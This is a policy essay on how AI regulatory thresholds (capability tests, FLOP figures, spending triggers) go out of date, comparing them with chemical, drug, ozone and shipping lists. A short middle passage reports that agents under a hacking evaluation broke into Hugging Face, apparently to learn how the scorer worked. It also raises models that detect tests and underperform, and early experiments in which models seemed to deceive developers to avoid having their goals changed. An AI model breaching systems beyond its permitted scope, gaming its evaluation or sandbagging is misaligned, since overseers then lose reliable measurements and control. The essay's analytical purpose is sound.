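Tests can go out of date even faster than FLOP figures. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* gives 30.16 per cent for that model on 24 July. Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a comparable basis.

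METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has reached the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and then finds the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As of May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A regulator could write a rule for models that complete 40-hour tasks, but METR's current tasks could not reliably show which models it covered.

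A test can still work as a trigger when many models pass it, if the law is meant to catch one fixed danger and the test measures that danger faithfully, because every model that passes should then be covered. But most tests are easier than the real tasks they stand for. While models fail such a test, it gives some assurance that they cannot do the real task. Once all the leading models pass, it no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, and somebody has to write a harder test. The problem is more immediate for a law aimed at the most advanced models, as the EU's is, because a test that every leading model passes cannot rank them.

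OpenAI's danger levels show how quickly models can move through a scale. The company's safety framework has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking ability on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra its first model at that level, as *Path to Astra* (2026) records. The two classifications were 208 days apart, while an unopposed change to the chemical schedules takes 360 days.

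That speed does not mean the levels were badly drawn, because they separated two quite different models, and OpenAI limited access to the more dangerous abilities of the second. But Critical is the highest level, so a model much more capable than Astra would get the same rating.

Unlike chemicals, models may also recognise when they are being tested. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents that look for the scorer are evidently responding to being scored. The incident does not show that these agents would have behaved differently outside a test, or that they hid any ability.

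A model that performed worse whenever it detected a test could stay below a capability threshold indefinitely. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute how well this predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. A developer would be covered once its total yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. The law could still impose duties concerning particular models, but whether it covered a developer would not depend on any model's properties.

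American law already regulates banks and insurers in this way, partly because their products change too fast for a rule about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that build the most advanced systems, so few would be affected. The trigger would not depend on whether a new ability came from pre-training, post-training or inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. A rule about large developers would have covered it because OpenAI made it.

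Rules for companies can also cover risks that no test of a finished model would reveal. A regulator could ask how a developer protects secret training methods, or how it would detect an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It could also ask about a model still in training.

Spending on one model is a much weaker trigger than spending by the whole company. A late version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending about $6 million on one of its models, far below that threshold. But Tech Policy Press' *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* notes that this figure covered only the cost of running the chips for pre-training. Analysts thought the company had spent many hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware alone. A rule based on total spending might well have covered DeepSeek, depending on the rule's threshold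 and how it counted equipment bought in earlier years.

The venture capital firm a16z prefers a revenue test, which some statutes have adopted. Its paper *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* objects that training costs are hard to assign when several companies train a model in turn. That is a real difficulty, though a16z invests in the start-ups that a revenue test would exempt. A revenue test could also miss a well-funded laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything.

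Any trigger based on size will miss a small developer with an efficient method. How serious this is depends on whether such a developer is likely to reach a dangerous capability first or to copy it later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training or running its released models. If discovery takes that much compute, the first developer to reach a new capability will probably be large enough for the law to cover.

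Copying a frontier capability costs far less than developing it. Epoch AI also found that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less. A small group could fine-tune such a model for a dangerous purpose without coming close to a spending threshold. A law aimed at large developers would give society some warning of a new danger but would not stop the danger from spreading.

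The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals fails in the same way. It doesn't have to be updated when chemists invent a compound, but its tonnage thresholds are too high to cover a small workshop making a nerve agent.

### Which replacements still need revising

Regulators could also pay less attention to training and more to use. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what people do with finished models, such as checking the identity of customers who rent computing power. Companies already sell technology that could support 15 of them. But Ansari judged none of them adequate against a government that wanted to evade it, and fine-tuning an open model can remove its safeguards. A second person checked only seven of Ansari's 20 ratings, with reasonable agreement. Watching individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more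 than counting a company's FLOP does.

All of these replacements leave something for officials to keep up to date.

| Replacement for a FLOP figure | What can stay fixed | What somebody must still revise |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly share of models | The percentage that regulators examine | The index that ranks the models |
| A capability threshold | The description of the dangerous ability | The tasks, pass mark and testing conditions |
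| A developer's total spending | The kind of company that the law covers | The sum of money |
| Monitoring of use | The duty to check customers and keep records | The signs of misuse to look for |

A spending trigger would need the least revision. Spending by the leading companies has risen quickly, so a fixed sum would gradually take in firms well behind the frontier. But lawmakers could tie the sum to an index, as they do for consumer loans, and nobody would have to decide each year how capable the latest models are. The law would, however, do little to regulate small developers who copy what large ones have discovered.

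A capability threshold covers small developers in principle, but regulators would have to keep revising the test instead of the number. That can still be an improvement, because legislators could describe the ability they fear in terms that need not change and leave the choice of tests to specialists. The OPCW's laboratories identified the poisons used on Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny without waiting for governments to list them. Their task was easier in one respect, because a poison's chemical signature stays the same from year to year. AI testers would need the authority and money to replace their tests within months, and access to models that companies have not yet released.

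## How fast a fixed compute figure loses its meaning

If regulators keep a FLOP figure, even as a first filter, how often they need to change it depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises. The main estimates range from about 2x to about 60x per year. A yearly review would keep the figure roughly right at the low end of that range, but at the high end the figure would be badly wrong again within a couple of months.

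### The usual estimate and its successor

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute later models need to reach a chosen performance target. If the requirement falls to a third in a year, efficiency has tripled. An early study of image recognition found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the target. Early models could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithmic progress looks unimportant. They might have needed a nearly unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so algorithmic progress then seems to explain almost everything.

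The usual figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the size of its training data, D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To account for progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2020 counts as larger than an identical one from 2015. They then fitted the growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three a year, halving roughly every eight months.

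This method assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date, which is untrue. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this objection potentially devastating and accepts that real progress might have been as much as nine times slower. The estimate also covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers taught models to reason at length.

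Epoch AI's researchers tried a different approach in December 2025. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

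capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models of different sizes from the same family use the same methods and data, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of k is the weak point because it comes from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. They also assume, without enough data to check, that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

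### Catching up with an earlier frontier

A law aimed at a fixed danger has to deal with more than the leading laboratory, so regulators also need to know how soon others can reach the same ability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Aaron Scher wrote the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was first author of its draft superintelligence treaty.

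Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from an index that averages ten tests. For each of several score levels, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

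The lines' slopes range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some lines connect only two models. At one level, the line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, but AI methods had not improved that much in a week. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

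A critic who replied to the post suspected that Grok 3 and one other model trained with a lot of compute accounted for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still hold. Developers may increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Newer models also tend to reason for longer, so some of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead. Scher compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because its answers are much longer.

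Still, the two were not far apart on the size of the effect. The critic agreed that a threefold fall per year was too low an estimate for catching up. For one level of performance, the critic predicted that the compute needed would fall about thirteenfold over the next year, and Scher predicted twentyfold.

Scher's treaty draft assumes a factor of about three per year. A tenfold safety margin would last about two years at that rate, but only nine months at a factor of 20 per year.

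Which rate applies also depends on how a law counts compute. Catch-up estimates include distilled models, which are trained to imitate a "teacher" model, and usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. If a law counted the teacher's compute too, that saving would disappear and the law's compute figure would go out of date more slowly.

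### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. They removed well-known improvements, such as better ways to adjust parameters during training, from a small modern model. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

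They then trained models of increasing size in two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth for a higher one. Extending these curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs, the gain might be only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the improvement in hardware.

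This is a bold extension, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and Gundlach and colleagues are projecting to runs more than 100,000 times as large. But if they are even roughly right, a limit of 10^25 FLOP goes out of date faster than one of 10^22. A treaty with limits at several levels, like the superintelligence draft, would then need a different rate of revision for each.

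Their second finding is a bigger problem for projecting past trends forwards. The latest transformers seem to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, because each is larger than the last and the transformer's advantage grows with size. Compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, they show a constant twofold advantage and no yearly gain. Lawmakers who chose 10^25 FLOP had transformers in mind, so a historical trend that mostly reflects the benefits of abandoning LSTMs is a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for GPT-4's abilities will fall.

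That could mean that even threefold a year is too high an estimate. But transformers were already standard by 2023, and Scher still found rapid falls from then on, which suggests otherwise. Better data and post-training probably explain much of the difference, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on either.

Epoch AI also suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of ten times a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that, and developers have spent billions on filtering training data and using other models to produce more of it. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training, is still about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but it acknowledges that this guess could easily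 change.

The newest figure is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year. The estimate with the most weight tracks the cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That measure suits Tadepalli's purpose, which is to estimate how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support, but it is the wrong one for a training threshold. Tadepalli also finds that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, more than any other input to the calculation.

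For a law concerned with anyone reaching an old capability, the estimate of three times a year is probably too low, and the estimate of 60 depends too much on a few steep trend lines. Epoch AI's 10, the critic's 13 and Scher's 20 are surprisingly close given how rough the methods are. But all three draw on much of the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence.

### The chemical timetable applied to a FLOP figure

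Suppose a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability needs

C / g^t

The table uses this to show how much the compute needed for a capability would change during the procedure that governments used for the Novichok agents. That revision took 600 days, compared with about 360 days for an unopposed one. The table starts with a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP on the day of the proposal. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

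| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | FLOP needed after 360 days | FLOP needed after 600 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

If g is 3, a figure that was right when a government proposed it would be three times too high when it took effect, even if nobody objected, and six times too high after a contested procedure. If g is 6, the figure would be nearly six times too high without objections and 19 times too high with them. The 240 days that the objections added would roughly double the error when g is 3 and more than triple it when g is 6.

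A sensible proposer would therefore choose the figure expected to be right on the day the change takes effect. With a good forecast, this would remove most of the error, but it would not correct the error that builds up in the years before anyone makes a proposal.

The formula also gives a rough timetable for reviews. To keep the figure from becoming more than twice as high as it should be, a regulator would have to halve it about every seven and a half months if g is 3, four and a half months if g is 6, and three months if g is 16. Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Heim and Koessler a pace of revision of "every couple of months", which would be necessary only if g were close to 60.

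The formula is only useful for looking a few years ahead, since the estimates behind it cover between two and eleven years of history. Over the 21 years in which no government proposed a change to the schedules, a steady g of 3 would cut 10^25 FLOP to about 10^15, which a single H100 chip can perform in about a second. No one has shown that a second of training on one chip could produce a model like GPT-4.

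### Two drifts in opposite directions

Each capability takes less compute to reach over time, but developers also train models with more compute, so a fixed figure comes to cover ordinary models too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, and they say growth is faster for the best model at each date.

A compute figure meant to mark a fixed danger must fall as creating that danger takes less compute, while one meant to mark the frontier must rise as frontier models use more. Suppose both figures start at 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to create the danger falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), the danger figure should be 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. If frontier compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the frontier figure should by then be 6.9 × 10^26, nearly 1,900 times as high.

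The trends do not cancel out, so the old figure does not stay about right. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of those three years would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 at the start, though it would seem ordinary beside its contemporaries. If the law is meant to cover the frontier, it should no longer cover this model. If it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, it is right to cover this one, but it misses models that now reach that level with less than 10^25 FLOP.

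Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the figure is for before anyone can revise it. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the figure over time. A law against models that help people make nerve agents would need to lower its figure over time. A law could have both figures, with a light duty to test for named dangers above the lower one and fuller duties above the higher one.

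The frontier figure would be hard to set in advance because training compute has not grown smoothly. A figure that started at GPT-4's training compute and grew by a factor of 4.1 each year would have reached 34 times that level after two and a half years, but most leading models in that period stayed below three times GPT-4's compute. Regulators would do better to base the figure on models that developers have recently built.

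### A figure that falls on schedule

If a threshold is meant to track a fixed danger, lawmakers could write its decline into the law. The figure would start at C and be divided by a preset factor, r, each year, so after t years it would be C / r^t. No committee would have to meet to lower it, and a government that wanted to stop the decline would have to propose a change. Developers could also look up the figure for any future date, which answers much of the complaint that a moving threshold makes planning impossible.

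The obvious risk is choosing the wrong rate. If the rule assumes a yearly rate of r and the true rate is g, the figure will be off by a factor of (g/r)^t after t years. If the rule assumed 3 and the true rate was 6, the figure would be eight times too high (2^3) after three years. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, it would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23, while the dangerous capability would need only 4.6 × 10^22. Developers could train dangerous models with compute between those two figures without coming to the regulator's attention. But a fixed figure would by then be 216 times too high, so even a schedule that underestimates the rate by half is much better than none.

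Overestimating the rate also does harm. Suppose the law adopted Epoch AI's best guess of 10. If the true rate were 2, at the bottom of its range, the figure would be 125 times too low after three years and would cover many harmless models. If the true rate were 50, the figure would be 125 times too high. With yearly corrections, the error before each correction would be at most fivefold. A schedule therefore works best alongside regular reviews. The schedule adjusts the figure between meetings, and each meeting resets the figure and the rate to match the latest tests.

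Progress may be too uneven for any schedule of reductions in the figure to track. Gundlach and colleagues think it comes in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. If so, a steadily falling figure would be too strict for years and then suddenly far too loose. Officials might not anticipate the change, because an invention whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

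As the figure falls, it also covers smaller developers. Sixteen H100 chips, the half-million-dollar cluster described in the superintelligence draft, would take about nine months to perform 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and about five weeks to perform 4.6 × 10^22. Many companies and universities could afford such a cluster. The duties attached to such a low figure would have to be light, or lawmakers would soon come under pressure to suspend the schedule.

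### When the figure is too small to enforce

A regulator who tracked algorithmic progress perfectly would eventually have a different problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI development even if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, assumes a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty and gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress.

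As training becomes more efficient, governments must keep lowering the compute limit, but they can enforce it only while a dangerous training run needs more chips than anyone can assemble unnoticed. Once a small cluster is enough, governments have to monitor small clusters too, which is more expensive and intrusive. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small sites, each within the rules. Barnett expects that if progress continues unchecked, this kind of governance will eventually become infeasible, for example when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

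The superintelligence draft does not restrict training below 10^22 FLOP. Under the drift formula, which is only a rough guide, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would fall to that level in a little over six years if g is 3, just under four years if g is 6, and about 20 months if g is 60. Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains at low compute, which suggests that the fall might slow down. Barnett gives no date. He argues that governments should act early because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance. That conclusion suits an institute campaigning for a halt, but it does follow from the uncertainty.

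Governments might try to slow the drift by capping compute. If big gains appear only in big training runs, a cap would reduce them, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would also make new ones harder to discover. Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is less encouraging. It listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original research had taken. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), or under a cap of eight H100 chips.

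That count leaves out failed experiments and the later work of proving that an idea works at scale, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers working under a cap would probably learn to use less compute. The two studies are compatible if inventing a method takes little compute and getting its full benefit takes a lot. In that case a cap would slow the drift without stopping it, and governments would still need something like the draft treaty's restrictions on research. Barnett ranks continued algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can take back a published method.

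A training limit can also fail before dangerous training becomes cheap. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it once trained. If one developer trains a dangerous model and its files leak, other people can use it without training anything. The files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett knows of no reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Lowering the FLOP figure after a leak would restrict only the training of new models.

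## Whether procedure or politics sets the pace: the record of other lists

Any plan to keep a FLOP figure current assumes that governments will use a revision procedure once they have one. The chemical schedules are a poor test of that assumption, because governments changed them only once in 23 years. Other lists have different rules and fuller records. If lists that governments can change by vote have kept up with events, while lists that need everyone's consent have not, the Convention's procedure probably held back revision of the schedules. If lists with easier rules have also gone unrevised when governments were secretive or hostile, a better procedure would have done little to keep the schedules current and might do little for AI thresholds.

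Five lists make useful comparisons. The Australia Group is an informal club of governments that coordinate export controls on the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A commission of 53 states decides which drugs to control under the UN drug conventions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) administers treaties on shipping, including the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The United States has long limited exports of fast computers using a measure of computing performance, which is the closest of the five to an AI threshold.

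| List | Who proposes | Who decides | Can one state block or opt out? | Time to take effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules | A member state | All members by silence, or the Conference after an objection | It can delay a change but not opt out | About a year if nobody objects | Proposed October 2018, in force June 2020 |
| Australia Group list | A participating government | All participants, by consensus | It can block; each government applies the list through its own law | No fixed period | Agreed February 2020, in American rules from 17 June 2020 |
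| Montreal Protocol adjustments | A party | The parties, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote with separate majorities of developing and other countries | Neither | Six months' notice before the meeting, then about eight months | Agreed September 2007, binding from 14 May 2008 |
| Drug schedules, 1961 convention | A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) | The commission, by a simple majority of those voting | Neither | On receipt of the UN's notice | Expert review October 2025, in force 29 May 2026 |
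| Drug schedules, 1971 convention | A party or the WHO | The commission, with at least 36 of 53 votes | It cannot block, but can decline some controls | 180 days after the notice | Expert review October 2025, effective from 25 November 2026 |
| SOLAS technical rules | A party | Two-thirds of the parties voting in committee, then all parties by silence | It cannot block, but can exempt itself by objecting | At least 18 months after adoption | Adopted November 2020, due in force 1 January 2024 |
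| American computer export limits | Federal agencies, often after lobbying by industry | The President, after notice to Congress | No other country could block a change | 180 days' notice from the late 1990s, later 60 | Raised in January 2002 |

### What easier rules achieved

In shipping, a new procedure made a difference. The IMO explains that its early treaties usually required two-thirds of the member countries to accept an amendment before it took effect. A government that did nothing effectively voted no. As more countries joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original treaty had. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

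The 1974 version uses tacit acceptance, which Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* describes as a way to bring amendments into force automatically unless states expressly reject them in time. The treaty text on i-law, a legal database, allows two years for objections, or as little as one if two-thirds of the governments voting agree. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*, a shipping website's explainer, gives the usual wait as 18 to 24 months.

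Tacit acceptance removed the delays that nobody had chosen, but governments can still choose a slower pace, and sometimes do. According to the IMO, they adopted SOLAS changes on keeping ships watertight in November 2020 and expected to bring them into force on 1 January 2024, more than three years later. Governments now bring most SOLAS changes into force together, every four years, so that shipbuilders can plan.

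The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows another comparison with the same members and subject, because it has two procedures for changing its controls. The parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals the protocol already controls, for example by bringing forward the date when production must stop. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that amendments need ratification while adjustments take effect automatically.

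In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, more quickly. IISD (2008) reports that the change became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008, 236 days after the meeting ended. The treaty's six-month wait started only when the UN sent its formal notice, which United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009) dates to 14 November 2007. An earlier adjustment agreed in London took 251 days, by the dates in Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and one agreed in Vienna took 242, by those in United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

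The Kigali Amendment, which added a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, took 808 days to go from adoption on 15 October 2016 to entry into force on 1 January 2019 (FCDO, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). Part of that wait was deliberate, since the amendment's text made 1 January 2019 the earliest possible date. Unlike an adjustment, the amendment bound only the countries that ratified it.

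Governments also used the quicker route, making seven rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2018. Many of the limits they adjusted were already falling on a timetable between reviews, without a new decision. Industrialised countries had to hold their consumption of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, at the 1986 level, then cut it to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. This timetable was easier to design than a declining FLOP figure would be, because a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whenever somebody makes it.

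The politics were easier too. *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* lists six proposals behind the 2007 change, from governments as different as those of the United States, Brazil, Mauritania and Micronesia. The treaty gave developing countries later deadlines and money to help them comply. Governments could also propose phasing out a refrigerant sooner without accusing anyone of hiding a weapon.

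Even the voting rule had to change before it suited most members. At first, the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could have blocked any adjustment. An amendment published by UNEP replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and other countries. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States and China could likewise block adjustments.

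### A list that Russia could not block

The Australia Group is a good test of whether Russian opposition held back the chemical schedules, because Russia does not belong to it. Its participants are 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2020), and China is not among them either. The group is "not a treaty" (*Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group*, 2020), so no parliament has to ratify a change to its list.

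The Australia Group's participants met in Bratislava on 6 February 2020, and on 28 February the group announced that it had agreed to add ingredients for Novichok agents. The United States added 24 ingredients to its export rules on 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS adds Australia Group decisions to Commerce Control List* (2020). That was 132 days after the meeting, faster than the Convention's procedure would normally allow.

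But the announcement came almost two years after the Salisbury attack and three months after the Convention's members had approved their own change. The group said its listing followed and complemented theirs. Its participants include the United States, Britain and other Western countries, some of whose governments had known about the Novichok programme since the 1990s. For more than two decades, Russia could not block changes to the group's list and those changes needed no ratification, yet the group added these ingredients only after the Convention's members had acted.

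This is the best evidence that the Convention's procedure did not cause most of the delay. More likely explanations are secrecy, since a public list of ingredients reveals something about how to make a weapon, and the shortage of reliable data that troubled the OPCW's scientific advisers. The comparison is imperfect because export controls on ingredients can burden companies that trade them for ordinary purposes, and the group may have hesitated for that reason too.

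When Alvira wrote in April 2022, the group's list and the schedules still did not cover the type of agent used on Alexei Navalny in 2020. The 1 October 2025 edition of the Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* does, however, include ingredients that are on no schedule, such as potassium fluoride.

Rivalry can still stop a list from changing when a hostile government has a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member, and every change to the lists needs consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has hindered updates, and other members have adopted their own controls outside the arrangement. They could not expel Russia because the arrangement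 has no formal way to do so and some countries would have opposed it.

### Votes on drugs

The UN drug conventions have several features that the chemical schedules lack. UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) explains that the WHO can start the process of scheduling a drug without waiting for a government, and that a WHO committee of independent experts assesses each drug. Under the 1961 convention, which covers drugs such as opioids and cocaine, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can only accept or reject the WHO's recommendation. While it waits for that recommendation, it can order countries to apply controls provisionally.

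The United Nations' 1971 *Convention on psychotropic substances*, which covers other mind-altering drugs, gives governments more discretion. The commission must accept the WHO's medical and scientific findings but can still refuse to list a drug for economic, social or legal reasons. In exceptional circumstances, a country can also decline some of the controls, but it must still apply the minimum set by the convention.

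This procedure still works when governments are quarrelling about other things. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report on the commission's March 2026 session, describes a more divided atmosphere and the end of the commission's long habit of deciding by consensus. The commission still voted at that session to control two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records votes of 48 to 0, with Qatar abstaining, and then 49 to 0 twice.

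The WHO's experts finished their review on 22 October 2025. Controls on the two opioids, which belong to a family called nitazenes, took effect on 29 May 2026, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). That was 219 days after the review ended, including about eleven weeks between the end of the session and the UN's notice to governments.

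But one of those opioids was first reported in 2023, the other in 2021, and the cannabinoid, MDMB-FUBINACA, in 2015. The early stage was slow here too, even though no government had a secret to protect. Some of the wait was reasonable. UNODC recorded only five detections of MDMB-FUBINACA in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so for years there may have been little to act on. However, the WHO relies heavily on evidence from overdoses and seized drugs, which exists only once people are using the drug, so the drug schedules also tend to change after people have come to harm.

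Makers of new drugs avoid controls by slightly altering a listed molecule, as a weapons chemist might by changing one side chain. The commission had added four other nitazenes in March 2025 (UNODC, *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force*, 2025). After the 2026 votes, China's delegate said that China already controls nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole categories. Voting quickly helps the commission less if it has to vote again on each new chemical relative of a drug it has already banned.

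Voting does not guarantee a quick decision when governments disagree. In January 2019 the WHO sent the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs eight recommendations on cannabis. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis related substances* (2020) reports that the commission did not vote until 2 December 2020, after nearly two years of discussion. It accepted one recommendation, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention, and did not follow the others. The joint proposal to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took less time, just over 13 months from submission to adoption, despite Russia's objection.

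### The Novichok agents under other rules

A rough calculation illustrates how much difference these procedures might have made after Salisbury. It does not come from a published source, and it assumes that governments would have applied each procedure to the OPCW's calendar without special meetings.

The Montreal Protocol requires proposals to be submitted six months before a meeting. Under that rule, the joint proposal of 16 October 2018 would have missed that November's Conference and waited for the one in November 2019. If the change had then taken as long to come into force as the 2007 ozone adjustment did, it would have applied from about 20 July 2020, six weeks later than it did. Under the SOLAS procedure, the change would have applied no earlier than May 2021, and Russia could have exempted itself from it.

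The 1961 drug convention's procedure would have been faster. If the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board could have started the process with its July 2018 report, and governments had voted the following March, the listing would have taken effect around the beginning of June 2019, a year earlier than it did. This allows eleven weeks for the notice. Most of the time saved comes from letting the scientists make the proposal and from voting without a separate period for objections.

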